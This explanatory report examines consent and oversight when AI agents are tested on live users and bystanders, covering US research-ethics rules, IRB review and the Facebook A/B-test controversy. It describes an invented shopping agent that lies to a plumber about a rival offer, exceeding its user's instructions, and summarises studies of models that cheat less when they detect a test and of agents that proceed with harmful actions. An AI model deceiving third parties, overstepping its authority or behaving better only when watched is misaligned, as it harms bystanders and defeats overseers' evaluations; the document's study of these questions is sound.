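# Consent and oversight for testing AI agents on live users and the public

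## What counts as testing an AI agent on people, and who is affected?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as sending email, buying goods or changing code. A chatbot can draft a complaint to an airline for the user to send, while an agent can send the complaint itself, read the airline's reply and write back. Developers try agents out on simulated inboxes and websites, but also on real ones. An in-deployment test is a trial of an AI system in real use, run at least partly to learn how it behaves.

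Unlike simulations, these tests involve real people, many of whom do not know that a test is going on. Some use the product but have not heard about the trial, while others have never used it and get an email from the agent. Nobody has settled who should approve such tests or what the company owes the people in them. Researchers who study human subjects, companies that experiment on their websites and makers of driverless cars have all faced versions of this problem and have dealt with it in quite different ways.

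After the Nazi medical experiments and the Tuskegee syphilis study in the United States, bioethicists wrote codes to protect research subjects. The main complaint, which Linnet Taylor of Tilburg University makes in the Issues in Science and Technology essay *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, is that social media and AI companies now experiment on people constantly without any institutional check. Part of the cause is "continual beta", the custom of releasing unfinished software and watching people use it.

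Taylor treats the arrival of generative AI as one large experiment on society, and counts among its results the lawyers who filed briefs with made-up citations. On that view almost any new product is an experiment, which gives a regulator little help in deciding what to review. The definition of an in-deployment test is narrower because it covers only trials run in order to learn something. But a company that logs everything its agent does and adjusts the agent every week is always learning, and can call the same activity a test or ordinary maintenance, whichever suits the company.

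### How an agent's mistakes reach other people

What an agent can do depends on what its owner connects it to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, notes in its *Technical primer* (2026) that agents can browse the internet and write and run code, and that the potential harm grows with their access. Much of an agent's value comes from the user not having to watch it. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that an agent can affect people other than the person who gave it the task, such as when a booking agent cancels another passenger's trip or a workplace agent sends a message in an employee's name.

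Trouble often starts with an instruction that leaves too much open. Someone who tells a shopping agent to get the best price probably does not mean by any method, but has not said so. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) treats this as a question of implied authority, the power an instruction gives without stating it, and warns that an agent with a poor grasp of consequences may exceed that authority by accident. An agent can also do damage by making too many requests. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) imagines a badly configured agent that checks prices millions of times an hour and slows another company's service for everyone else. The company can see the traffic but cannot tell whose account is behind it.

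*SEAM* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, found that whether agents notice a harm and stop depends heavily on how the information reaches them. When the user's request stated the harm, the agents opened the relevant page, found the harm confirmed there and stopped. When the same evidence appeared only on screen during the task, they reached the page that contained it and still went ahead. When the evidence was in an extra email off the direct path of the task, they opened the email in at most 6% of runs and took the harmful action in more than 92%. They stopped in eight of the nine runs in which they did open it. A stranger's interests usually enter a task this way, as a detail in a message rather than as part of the request.

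Other people can also lose out when the agent makes no mistake. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so that the rest of the team struggles to find one. They studied the effect in a simulated grid where a user and a second person each try to reach a goal while an assistant moves boxes to help the user. They measured each person's "empowerment", roughly how much that person's actions influence what happens next. They counted the second person as disempowered if the trained assistant left them with less empowerment than a reference assistant did, such as one that acts at random. This happened in 27% to 96% of the generated grids, depending on the conditions. The simulation gives little idea of how often the problem will occur in offices, but an assistant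 can evidently harm others without malice or malfunction, just by working for one person in a place they share.

### Volunteers, users nobody told, and bystanders

Volunteers have agreed to try an unfinished agent and know that the developer is monitoring how it performs. Uninformed users know they are using the product, and have probably accepted its terms of service, but do not know that their version is being tested. Bystanders are people whom the test affects although they do not use the system and are not intended subjects of the test, such as a colleague left without a meeting room or a passenger left without a trip.

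Volunteers who agree to test an AI agent cannot consent on behalf of the people the agent writes to. If the agent has an email account, those people may soon outnumber the volunteers. Someone who volunteers to test one company's agent is also a bystander when another company's agent sends them a message.

*Prototype Ethics* (2025), a dissertation by Joost Mollen, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, describes how research outside the laboratory involves the public. Its examples range from driverless cars on public roads to mood-altering lamps in nightlife streets. Anyone who lives in or passes through the test area becomes part of the test and is exposed to its risks and data collection, sometimes without knowing. This makes it hard to distinguish taking part in research from going about one's day.

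People affected by a test have very different options when something goes wrong. A volunteer can report the fault and quit. A user who knew nothing of the trial can still complain to the company and cancel. A bystander often has no account and does not know which company to contact. Shi and DiFranzo checked 63 public documents about agent systems, mostly research papers, to see which controls they made visible. Forty clearly showed how the system handles the agent's access to tools, and 37 showed how it monitors and records what the agent does. Two clearly showed how to recover from a wrong action, and one showed a way for anyone to contest an action. The sample was not representative, and companies may have unpublished complaint procedures, though these would be of little use to a bystander.

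### Four forms of in-deployment test

An A/B test randomly gives users one of two versions of a product and compares the results. One version of an agent might ask the user before every purchase, and the other only before purchases above $50. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference in refunds between the groups probably comes from the change. Users seldom hear about the test. Mollen quotes several scholars who observe that companies rely on their terms of service for permission, and that the rules binding academic researchers, such as the Common Rule for research on people in the United States, generally don't cover company experiments.

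In a staged rollout, a company releases an agent to successively larger groups, such as 1% of subscribers, then 10%, then everyone, with a chance to stop between stages. The main purpose is to limit damage by catching faults while few people are exposed, which works only if somebody is looking for them. The early users are therefore test subjects, whether or not the company calls them that. The percentages include only users, so if each agent can write to a hundred people, even a small first stage may affect many bystanders.

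In a labelled research preview, the developer tells people that the agent is experimental and lets them decide whether to use it. This comes closest to asking for consent, at least where people read the label and have a reasonable alternative. However, people who receive the agent's emails never see the label.

The remaining form is an evaluation with live internet access. Evaluators give the agent a set task, often before release, and let it reach real websites. AISI did this in its hacking tests to give agents the tools a real attacker would have, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), and it tightened the access after agents acted against real people in July 2026. Agents can also get access by accident. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, traces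 four such incidents to a misconfiguration. These evaluations have no customer, so "real use" is a loose term for them, but the agent still acts on the real world, and every outsider it reaches is a bystander.

### Why developers test in the field

According to Mollen, the standard rationale for field research of every kind is that a technology has to be tested where people will use it, because some of what happens there is difficult or impossible to reproduce under controlled conditions. When an agent is tested in a simulation, much of what is missing is the behaviour of real people. A real shopkeeper, for example, may misread the agent's message or take offence, but a simulated one gives only the sort of answers its programmers thought of.

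Testing before release is also short of time and money. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that the pace of development and the cost of computing were squeezing the researchers who evaluate the strongest models. The public later finds out about whatever those researchers do not get to. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) notes that developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended, which makes it more important to track what agents do while people are using them.

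A newer reason is that models increasingly detect when they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for this ability, explains that detection makes test results unreliable because a model may behave better than it would in real use, or worse if it treats the simulation as having no consequences. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of some of their experiments because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

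The evidence is mixed on whether models that suspect a test act on that suspicion. In a forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) draws on Anthropic's own report about Mythos 5.2. A review of the model's internal activity linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made in 43% of the test transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of the direction or size of the effect on those choices.

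In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that invites cheating, with and without an opening line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark. The line cut cheating by Anthropic's Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%, but cheating by the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison rests on a single task. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. Both results could be right, since Fable 5.1 fits Knecht's finding and Fable 5.2 does not. If later models resemble Fable 5.2, they will look better behaved in the laboratory than they are in real use, and developers will have a stronger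 reason to study real use.

Testing in real use does not fully solve the problem. Järviniemi and colleagues note that some models refer to being in a simulation even when they are deployed, and a model that mistakes a real person for a simulated one may treat that person with less care. Telling everyone about a field test also makes it less realistic, because a shopkeeper who knows that an AI is haggling may haggle differently. Developers who want realistic results therefore have a reason not to tell people, besides the trouble and expense of asking for consent.

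### An invented example: the agent and the plumber

Suppose a company with 5 million email subscribers builds an agent that can read and send their mail and shop for them. It gives the agent to a random 1% of subscribers, or 50,000 people, and compares them with the rest. If nothing alarming happens in the first month, it will give the agent to 10%. The trial is therefore both an A/B test and the first stage of a staged rollout. If each subscriber's agent writes to ten outsiders in that month, up to half a million outsiders will receive its messages.

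One of the chosen subscribers has a leaking pipe and a $480 quote from a local plumber. She asks the agent to get the price down. The agent writes to the plumber from her address and in her name, and none of its messages mentions an AI. It falsely claims that she has a cheaper offer and proposes $350. The plumber replies twice between jobs and settles for $400.

The subscriber accepted the terms of service when she opened her account, chose to give the agent this errand, and knows that she is using an AI. She is still an uninformed user, because she does not know that the company is comparing her with other subscribers to decide whether to keep the feature. She also did not ask the agent to bluff, and whether "get the price down" allowed it to is a question of implied authority. If the company had labelled the agent a research preview and invited her to join, she would be a volunteer. The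 plumber would be a bystander in either case, because agreeing to a price does not include agreeing to take part in a test.

The plumber is $80 worse off and has spent time arguing with software. Another firm may have lost the job because of the discount. The subscriber has saved $80, but the software bluffed in her name, and if the plumber finds out, she may have to look for someone else for her next repair.

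The company's logs hold the subscriber's instruction, the agent's messages, and the plumber's replies, name, phone number and prices. The company counts the errand as a success because the price fell and the subscriber rated it well. It does not record the plumber's lost time or whether the plumber would have objected to the trial. The plumber would probably complain to the subscriber, believing that she wrote the emails.

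## What do research-ethics rules require, and when do they cover a company's AI test?

Under American law, whether anyone had to ask the plumber for consent depends mostly on who paid for the trial. A university using a federal grant would have had to submit its plan to an institutional review board (IRB), the committee that must approve much of the research on people in the United States. A company using its own money usually would not, even if its agent sent the plumber the same emails.

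These requirements go back to the Tuskegee study. From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service followed about 400 Black men in Alabama who had syphilis. It did not tell them their diagnosis, and it withheld treatment even after penicillin became the standard cure. After the press exposed the study, Congress set up a national commission, which published the Belmont Report in 1979. The report sets out three principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves whether to take part and protecting those who cannot decide. Beneficence means keeping harm small and making sure the likely benefits justify it. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly.

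The Common Rule, first published in 1991, turned these principles into a federal regulation. It changed little until a major revision in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), a briefing for Congress. The rule applies to a study only if it meets several conditions, and a company's AI test can fail nearly any of them.

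### What counts as research, and who is a subject

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Testing and evaluation can qualify, whether or not the organisation calls the work research. The definition excludes journalism and scholarship about particular people, public health surveillance, criminal investigations and national-security operations.

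The rule does not list product testing among its exclusions, so whether it covers a company's test depends largely on how one interprets "generalizable", which the rule does not define. A company that compares two versions of a shopping agent to choose one for its own subscribers can argue that it is learning only about its product. That argument is harder to make if the company plans to publish a paper on how tradespeople respond to AI bargaining, even though a plumber might receive the same emails in both cases.

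A human subject is a living person whom an investigator gathers information about by intervening or interacting with them, or whose identifiable private information the investigator obtains, uses or generates. Intervening includes changing a person's surroundings for research purposes, so having an agent email someone would probably qualify. Private information includes information that people provide for a specific purpose and reasonably expect not to be made public, such as medical records. It is debatable whether a plumber's quote to one customer is private, but a quote with a name and phone number attached is certainly identifiable.

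Because of the words "about whom", the rule protects the people researchers study, but an agent can affect many others. Researchers who study how far plumbers drop their prices are gathering information about plumbers, so the plumbers are subjects. If the researchers study only whether subscribers like the agent, and never look at the replies, they can argue that a plumber is not a subject, even though the plumber loses the same $80. Risks to anyone else come up mainly in institutions' duty to promptly report unanticipated problems involving "risks to subjects or others", which applies only after something has gone wrong.

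### Which sponsors must follow the rule, and which studies are exempt

The rule covers research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, if the agency has applied the rule to that research. Institutions with federal research money give a written assurance that they will comply, and an agency can suspend or end its support if they do not. The government can attach such conditions to its grants without regulating everyone who runs an experiment, but the threat of losing support does not affect a company that receives no grants.

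Research-ethics rules sometimes cover private companies. The Food and Drug Administration has its own rules on human subjects for the medical products it regulates, so a company that tests a medical AI system may need ethics review regardless of who funds the test. The Common Rule also lets agency heads extend its requirements to other research that their agency regulates, so an agency with authority over some kind of AI agent could, in principle, require review of the tests.

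Eight categories of research on human subjects are exempt, including ordinary classroom research, many surveys and interviews, taste tests and evaluations of public benefit programmes. The exemption for "benign behavioral interventions" covers brief, harmless activities that are unlikely to offend, such as playing an online game, but only if the subjects are adults who agree beforehand. If the researchers mislead them about the study, they must have agreed to that as well. The exemption therefore doesn't cover even a mild test in which an agent writes to a plumber who thinks it is a customer, because the plumber hasn't agreed to take part or to be misled.

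The rules also exempt research that reuses existing records if, for example, the researchers record the information without identities, contact nobody and do not try to work out who the people are. Companies hold large amounts of such records, so this exemption matters whenever they share data with universities.

### What a review board has to decide

An IRB has at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other tie to the institution. Members with a conflict of interest may not take part in the review. The board can approve a study, require changes or reject it, and the institution's officials cannot overrule a rejection. The board can also suspend a study that causes unexpected serious harm.

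To approve a study, the board must find that the study avoids unnecessary risk to subjects, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the benefits to subjects and the importance of the knowledge, and that subjects are selected fairly. The board also checks the arrangements for consent and privacy and, where appropriate, for monitoring the data to keep subjects safe. Studies on people who are easy to pressure, such as children and prisoners, need extra safeguards.

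Under the rule, boards should also not count among the risks the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as its effects on public policy. This keeps a board from blocking a study because it dislikes where the findings might lead. In the example, the board could consider the plumber's $80 if the plumber is a subject. It could not consider that plumbers across the country might earn less if the company uses the results to build a better haggler for all 5 million subscribers. With a new drug, a regulator normally decides later whether the findings justify selling it. A company that tests its own agent can apply the results to everyone the next day, so the effects that the board must ignore may be large and may come soon.

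To obtain informed consent, researchers must explain the purpose, the procedures, the foreseeable risks and whom to contact, and must make clear that people can refuse or stop without penalty. They must present the information most likely to affect the decision first. Most terms of service would not meet this standard. Many also limit the company's liability, while a research consent form cannot release anyone from liability for negligence.

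A board can waive consent if it finds that all of these conditions hold:

- The research involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects.
- The researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver.
- If they use identifiable information, they could not practicably do the research without the identities.
- The waiver will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare.
- Whenever appropriate, the subjects will receive further information afterwards.

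Minimal risk means that the probability and magnitude of the expected harm or discomfort are no greater than in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. This is most naturally read as the risk to each person, so small losses to different people are not added together. If the agents in the example take five minutes from each of half a million outsiders, they take about 42,000 hours in total, but the risk to each outsider may still be minimal.

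### The plumber under three sponsors

Suppose a university team runs the trial on a federal grant, using the company's software, to learn how small businesses respond to AI bargaining. The work is research because the team wants findings that hold beyond this one product. The team will study the subscribers' ratings and the plumbers' replies, so both groups are subjects, and the rule applies because the grant is federal. No exemption fits, because bargaining is not a survey and the plumbers have not agreed to take part. The team therefore needs approval before the agent writes to anyone, even if all its earlier work was done in simulation.

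The board would probably make the team ask the subscribers for consent, since the company can easily write to them. The plumbers are harder to ask, because nobody knows in advance whom the agents will contact. Mollen calls this the identification problem, since duties such as obtaining consent require knowing who is affected. Telling the plumbers would also make the test less realistic, which is another reason to waive their consent.

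It is debatable whether the risk is minimal. Customers bargain with plumbers every day and some bluff, but here the researchers' own software makes up a rival offer. A board could require changes, such as a ban on false claims and a limit on the discount. It could also make the team write to the plumbers afterwards to tell them that an AI had sent the emails. The rule would not require anyone to repay the $80. In studies with more than minimal risk, researchers must tell subjects whether any compensation is available for injuries, but they do not have to offer any.

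If the company runs the trial alone, the rule requires neither review nor consent, because no federal agency supports the trial or has made the rule apply to it. This holds however large the risk, even if the agent could empty the plumber's bank account, although other laws, such as those against fraud, would still apply. With a federal grant, the company could still try arguing that the rule didn't cover the trial because its purpose was to improve a product rather than produce generalizable knowledge.

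In the third case, the company runs the trial by itself and later gives its logs to a university. If it first removes everything that would readily identify people, the study has no human subjects, because the researchers have interacted with nobody and hold no identifiable information. The Congressional Research Service confirms that the rule does not cover research of this kind. If the names are still in the logs, the people in them may be subjects. The researchers could then ask the board to waive consent, or use the exemption for existing records if they record nothing that identifies anyone.

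The university's board does not judge the emails in any of these variants, because the company sent them before the university got involved. The researchers could reach much the same findings as the team with the grant, without anyone having reviewed the part that cost the plumber $80. If the researchers had helped design the trial, the board would have much better grounds to treat the emails as part of the university's research.

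Removing names may also protect the plumber less than it seems, because emails about a leaking pipe can reveal a town, a trade and a writing style. A Congressional Research Service briefing reports concerns that AI is making it easier to identify people from supposedly anonymous data. The rule requires agencies to review what counts as identifiable at least every four years. The briefing also leaves open whether current protections are enough when researchers reuse identifiable information to develop AI applications.

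### State law and the planned federal revision

The Code of Federal Regulations leaves stricter state and local laws in force. Maryland has had such a law since 2002, which requires anyone who does research on human subjects to follow the federal rules, whoever pays for the work. A company testing its agent on people in Maryland is therefore not exempt just because it has no federal grant.

A company can still argue that its test is not research in the federal sense, because Maryland law adopts the federal definitions along with the duties. This gives the company a reason not to plan openly to publish what it learns, since doing so makes the test look more like research and strengthens the case for review. It is also uncertain how far the law applies to an online test that a company runs from another state.

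The federal government proposed extending the Common Rule to clinical research without federal funding. *Response to the Common Rule NPRM* (2015), from COGR, an association of research universities, called the proposal highly controversial and urged the government to drop it. The scope provision in the 2017 revision does not include the extension. Because the proposal concerned clinical research, it would not have covered tests of a shopping agent.

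Review requirements may become lighter. HHS, the federal health department, said in its 2026 regulatory agenda that it was considering revising the Common Rule, including by widening exemptions. PRIM&R's *Public Policy Research Ethics Resources*, a policy tracker for research-ethics professionals, adds that the plan includes more flexibility for minor changes to approved studies. The *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* from APLU, an association of public universities, lists the revision at the proposed-rule stage.

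The Israeli science journalist Blizovsky (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Plans to Ease Oversight of Human Research*, a Hebrew-language article, that HHS had not published the wording of the new exemptions by early October. According to the article, the department acknowledges that some studies would receive less oversight and that institutions might apply the changes differently. The 2017 version of the rules remains in force for now, and eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2026), the government's online edition, listed the same sections in June 2026 as the 2021 print edition. The changes announced so far would reduce the oversight burden on universities that study AI agents, but would not extend the rules to companies that pay for their own tests.

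### Mollen's case against exempting companies

In *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, Mollen (2024) argues that it is easy to explain why the law's coverage depends on who funds the research, but harder to justify it. Scholars had already debated why research faces stricter rules than similar activities elsewhere. For instance, a scientist needs approval to interview people, but a journalist does not. Mollen observes that the rules also differ within research. Ethics review of scientific research is compulsory, external and able to stop a study, while companies that have ethics committees or guidelines mostly regulate themselves. Mollen considers whether differences in risk, setting, purpose or professional role could justify treating the two kinds of research differently.

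Mollen's examples of dangerous tests outside the rules include an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian and Dutch police experiments with crime prediction, which Amnesty International said violated human rights. Plenty of research inside the rules is harmless. The two categories therefore overlap in risk, but their average risk may still differ. A regulator might reasonably exclude a category with low average risk if reviewing all of it costs too much. But funding is a poor guide to risk. The Common Rule's exemptions and minimal-risk threshold are a better guide, and they could sort company tests as they already sort university studies.

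Companies and universities run tests on the same streets and websites, so the setting does not separate them either. If researchers may observe public behaviour without consent, as some scholars hold, that would apply to both. Purpose does not separate them, because universities do commercial research and companies sometimes work on social problems or follow their curiosity. If anything, purpose seems to count against the companies, since an IRB weighs the risks against the importance of the knowledge, and knowledge that a company keeps to itself is less useful to everyone else.

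Mollen has more difficulty with the argument from professional role. Doctors and lawyers have special duties, and university scientists may too, because the public pays for their work and needs to be able to trust it. Mollen replies that companies also depend on trust and use public infrastructure for their tests, and that government bodies often run publicly funded experiments without ethics review. If duties depended on how a profession sees itself, the strictest duties would fall on those most willing to accept them. Mollen still calls this part of the argument "somewhat inconclusive".

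Whatever the answer to that question, when two partners in a project face different rules, they can move the problematic part to the partner with fewer rules. Mollen calls this "research ethics regulatory arbitrage". Something similar happened with Facebook's experiment on users' emotions. Cornell University's board found no review necessary because the university's researchers were working with data that Facebook had already collected. Mollen does not accuse those researchers of deliberately avoiding review, but others could easily use the same arrangement to do so, as the logs in the plumber example show.

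Neither argument settles whether companies should face more review or universities less. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann, whom Mollen quotes, makes the same point about social media, arguing that if companies need not worry about consent or oversight, people should discuss exempting academics too. Mollen thinks the case for raising the standard is stronger but leaves others to make it. Raising the standard would not require copying the Common Rule. In the later dissertation, Mollen argues that real-world research needs some rules of its own because it cannot uphold norms such as informed consent and the right to withdraw without changing drastically.

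### Objections to extending review

The obvious practical objection to IRB review is delay. A majority of the IRB members at a meeting must approve a study unless it qualifies for a faster procedure. Researchers must also get approval before they change an approved study, except to remove an immediate hazard. A company that updates its agent every week would have to pause updates during the test or seek approval for each one. Under the faster procedure, a single experienced reviewer can approve minor changes and some minimal-risk studies. But a new underlying model may change how the agent treats everyone it writes to, and it is unclear whether a board should consider that minor.

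Delay can also reduce safety. The Common Rule covers research but not product releases. If Congress extended it to companies unchanged, a company could avoid the board by releasing the agent to all 5 million subscribers at once and not setting out to learn anything general from the results. The plumber would be no safer, and the company would be less likely to notice the bluffing. Any review of tests therefore has to come with some control over untested releases, or be light enough that companies don't try to avoid it.

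Critics also worry that review boards will overreach. Companies test button colours and the wording of subject lines, and a committee that read every proposal would waste a lot of time and might delay harmless work out of caution. Exemptions could cover these tests, but somebody has to decide which tests qualify, and a company that classifies its own tests has an interest in finishing them quickly. Blizovsky raises the same problem about the planned federal revision, asking how to lighten review without leaving the assessment of risk to someone who wants the study finished quickly.

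Companies could instead set up review boards voluntarily. Polonioli and colleagues, whose proposals Mollen discusses, suggest internal boards for A/B tests, along with compensation for participants, a list of ethical questions for staff, and standards set by journals and conferences. A company could copy the stronger features of an IRB by including an outside member, barring people with a stake in the project from voting, keeping written minutes, and preventing executives from overturning a refusal. It could also hire an outside board, as the Common Rule allows universities to do. An internal board would probably know the product better than an outside one and might answer within days.

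But the company can ignore or abolish such a board as soon as it gets in the way of a launch. Polonioli and colleagues admit that their scheme depends largely on voluntary adoption, and Grimmelmann calls self-regulation without regulatory oversight "a cruel joke at the expense of users". A study of the European information technology industry by Stahl and colleagues found that innovators recognised some ethical concerns but dealt with them piecemeal, concentrating on immediate issues and legal compliance. The study was about responsible innovation in general and did not test review boards, so it is better evidence against relying on good intentions than against a board with a real veto.

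Mollen concedes that nobody has shown convincingly that compulsory review prevents harm. Abuses in unregulated research prove that such research can go wrong, but not that a board would have stopped it, and there is little evidence that research-ethics rules make participants safer. This objection is weaker against the duty to ask people than against board review. Respect for persons is a reason to tell the subscriber that she is in an experiment even if it does her no harm, and an auditor can easily check whether the company told her. Holding up a launch for weeks so that a board can review it is justified only if the board catches problems the company would have missed, such as an agent that invents rival offers, and there is hardly any evidence of how often boards would do so.

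## Is it wrong to run A/B tests on users without asking them?

Companies run most A/B tests without anyone outside hearing about them. A test that ran on Facebook for a week in January 2012 started the public argument over whether companies must ask their users first. It involved no AI agent and probably did little harm, but people on both sides still use it to support their views.

### The Facebook study

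Kramer, Guillory and Hancock studied whether people catch emotions from reading their friends' posts, without talking to those friends (*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, 2014). During the study, Kramer worked at Facebook, and Guillory and Hancock were at Cornell University.

Facebook's News Feed shows each user a selection of friends' posts, since friends usually write more than anyone can read. The researchers changed the selection for 689,003 people who used the site in English. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a standard list. One group's feeds omitted some positive posts, and another's omitted some negative ones. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being omitted on a given viewing, depending on the user's ID number. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds omitted a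 similar proportion of posts at random. Users could still find the omitted posts on their friends' pages.

The researchers then counted emotional words in the participants' own posts. People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words, by 0.1 percentage points, and more negative ones, by 0.04 points. People who saw fewer negative posts used fewer negative words, by 0.07 points, and more positive ones, by 0.06 points. Participants wrote about 200 words each that week on average, so the largest of these effects was about one fewer positive word for every five people. In standardised terms, which compare a difference with the usual spread between people, no effect on emotional words was larger than 0.02, a tenth of the 0.2 that psychologists conventionally call small.

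Word counts are a crude measure of mood, and a tiny average effect could hide a larger one on a few vulnerable people. Kramer and colleagues also argued that small effects matter on a network of Facebook's size. By their estimate, even the smallest effect would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. A study can be important in total and nearly harmless to each participant, but researchers who cite the total to show that their findings matter are in an awkward position if they then cite the small effect on each person to explain why they didn't need to ask.

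The researchers did not ask the participants. According to their paper, all users had agreed to Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened an account, "constituting informed consent for this research". Cornell's IRB did not review the study because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. But the paper credits all three authors with designing the research and only Kramer with carrying it out and analysing the data. If the Cornell researchers helped design the experiment, it is hard to see why the board treated it as Facebook's alone.

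After the paper caused an outcry, the journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, published an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. Verma accepted that the Common Rule did not bind Facebook or prevent the authors from using its data. But the journal's policy was to follow the rule, and Verma was concerned that Facebook might not have fully respected informed consent and users' chance to opt out. Facebook later apologised and promised to revise its internal review, as Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* recounts.

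### Grimmelmann's case for research rules

Soon after the outcry, the dating site OkCupid disclosed that it had told some pairs of users they were good matches when its algorithm had predicted the opposite. *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users* (Grimmelmann, 2015) treats both cases as social psychology experiments because each company changed people's surroundings to see how they would react. A university researcher who did the same would typically need informed consent and an IRB's approval.

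Grimmelmann checks the experiments against those rules and finds that they met almost none of the requirements. According to AcaWiki's summary of the article, accepting terms of service is not informed consent, because users had no chance to opt out of the experiments. Facebook included minors in its sample without asking their parents. Nobody told the participants about the study afterwards, so many never learned that they had been in one. The Hastings Center's *Clicking 'Accept' Is Not Informed Consent*, written eight years after the Facebook paper, makes a similar complaint about LinkedIn, whose main user agreement runs to 14 pages. The essay argues that research subjects should at least know that they are subjects. IRBs already have a procedure for studies that full disclosure would spoil, in which people agree to take part and learn the details later.

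Grimmelmann's most urgent worry is "IRB laundering", which closely resembles Mollen's regulatory arbitrage between universities and companies. Grimmelmann would also extend the Common Rule to companies' research on social media users, and suggests that experimenting on people without telling them may be a deceptive trade practice, which the Federal Trade Commission could act against. These proposals would not ban experiments, and in an earlier essay, *Illegal, Immoral, and Mood-Altering* (2014), Grimmelmann accepts that companies may experiment if they get consent and review.

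Grimmelmann and a colleague, Leslie Meltzer Henry, also told Maryland's attorney general that Facebook and OkCupid had broken the state's 2002 research law, MediaPost reported. Both companies denied wrongdoing, according to the University of Maryland, Baltimore's *Was Facebook's Secret Experiment Illegal?*. Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board Approval Is Illegal* objected that, on this reading, very basic product changes in all sorts of industries would risk breaking the law.

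Techdirt's objection is a problem for any broad rule. Facebook adjusts the News Feed all the time, and Google once ran 41 experiments to find the shade of blue that got the most clicks on advertisements, according to a commentary from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health-law institute at Harvard. Hardly anyone thinks Google should have asked permission for each shade. Grimmelmann therefore needs a way to separate the shades of blue from the false matches. Both are experiments, but they differ in what each company did to people.

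### Meyer's reply: the A/B illusion

Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist, agrees with some of this. She co-wrote an article in *Nature* arguing that the Facebook and Cornell researchers should have sought IRB review voluntarily and told the subjects afterwards. She disagrees with people who object to the experiment but would have said nothing if the company had changed the product for everyone. Meyer (2015), in *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation*, calls this mistake the "A/B illusion".

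Meyer's main example comes from a newspaper article she wrote with the psychologist Christopher Chabris, which she defends in *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion*. A chief executive worries that some employees save too little for retirement. She suspects they would save more if their annual letter mentioned what colleagues of the same age were saving. The executive may send everyone the old letter, or the new one on a hunch, without asking for the employees' consent. But if she changes every letter and savings rise, she cannot tell whether the letter was the reason, and it might even have discouraged saving. To find out, she has to send each version to a random half of the employees. If she explains the plan in advance, they may behave differently and spoil the comparison. Meyer argues that if both letters are acceptable, choosing at random who gets which cannot wrong anyone.

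Meyer applies the same reasoning to Facebook. Some earlier studies suggested that friends' cheerful posts made people feel worse about their own lives, and others that gloomy posts brought them down. These studies could not settle the question, and only Facebook could run a large enough experiment on its feed. Meyer thinks a company with conflicting evidence about whether its product hurts people treats them worse if it chooses not to find out than if it runs a low-risk test.

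*Terracotta*, a paper on a tool for classroom experiments, similarly points out that a teacher who tries something new on a whole class is running an uncontrolled experiment, with the same risk of giving students inferior treatment as a controlled one. The teacher then judges by impression whether the new method worked.

Meyer sets limits on the argument that its admirers tend to leave out. It covers low-risk tests of how a practice affects the people subject to it, and only when asking them first would spoil the result, not when it would merely be inconvenient. The people who bear the risk must also stand to benefit from the findings. She has in mind a company's continuing users and employees, "not transient passers-by with no ongoing relationship to the company". She favours having a group with less at stake in the study review the plan beforehand. She also thinks a company that gets important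 results should act on them or, in some cases, at least publish them so that users can decide for themselves.

She also accepts that stopping a practice may be better than either testing it or continuing it untested. If Facebook tried to tilt an election through the News Feed, the right response would be to stop it, and nobody would need to test how well it worked.

The law professor Ryan Calo objected on Twitter that not all A/B tests are fine just because some are, and that companies sometimes experiment to extract more money from customers. Meyer replied that her conditions exclude such tests. But users who don't know about a test can't check whether it meets those conditions, so someone else has to check for them.

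### Do people object to experiments or to what is in them?

Public outcries are a poor guide to what most people think, because people who don't mind an experiment rarely write to a newspaper about it. To measure the A/B illusion, Meyer, Heck and colleagues therefore ran 16 studies with 5,873 people, reported in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019). Each participant read about one decision and rated it from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate).

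In the first study, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a checklist that may prevent deadly infections. Some participants read that the director prints the checklist on the doctors' badges, and others that the director hangs it on posters. The rest read that the director randomly assigns patients to a doctor with the badge or a room with the poster. On average, participants rated the badge 3.93, the poster 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

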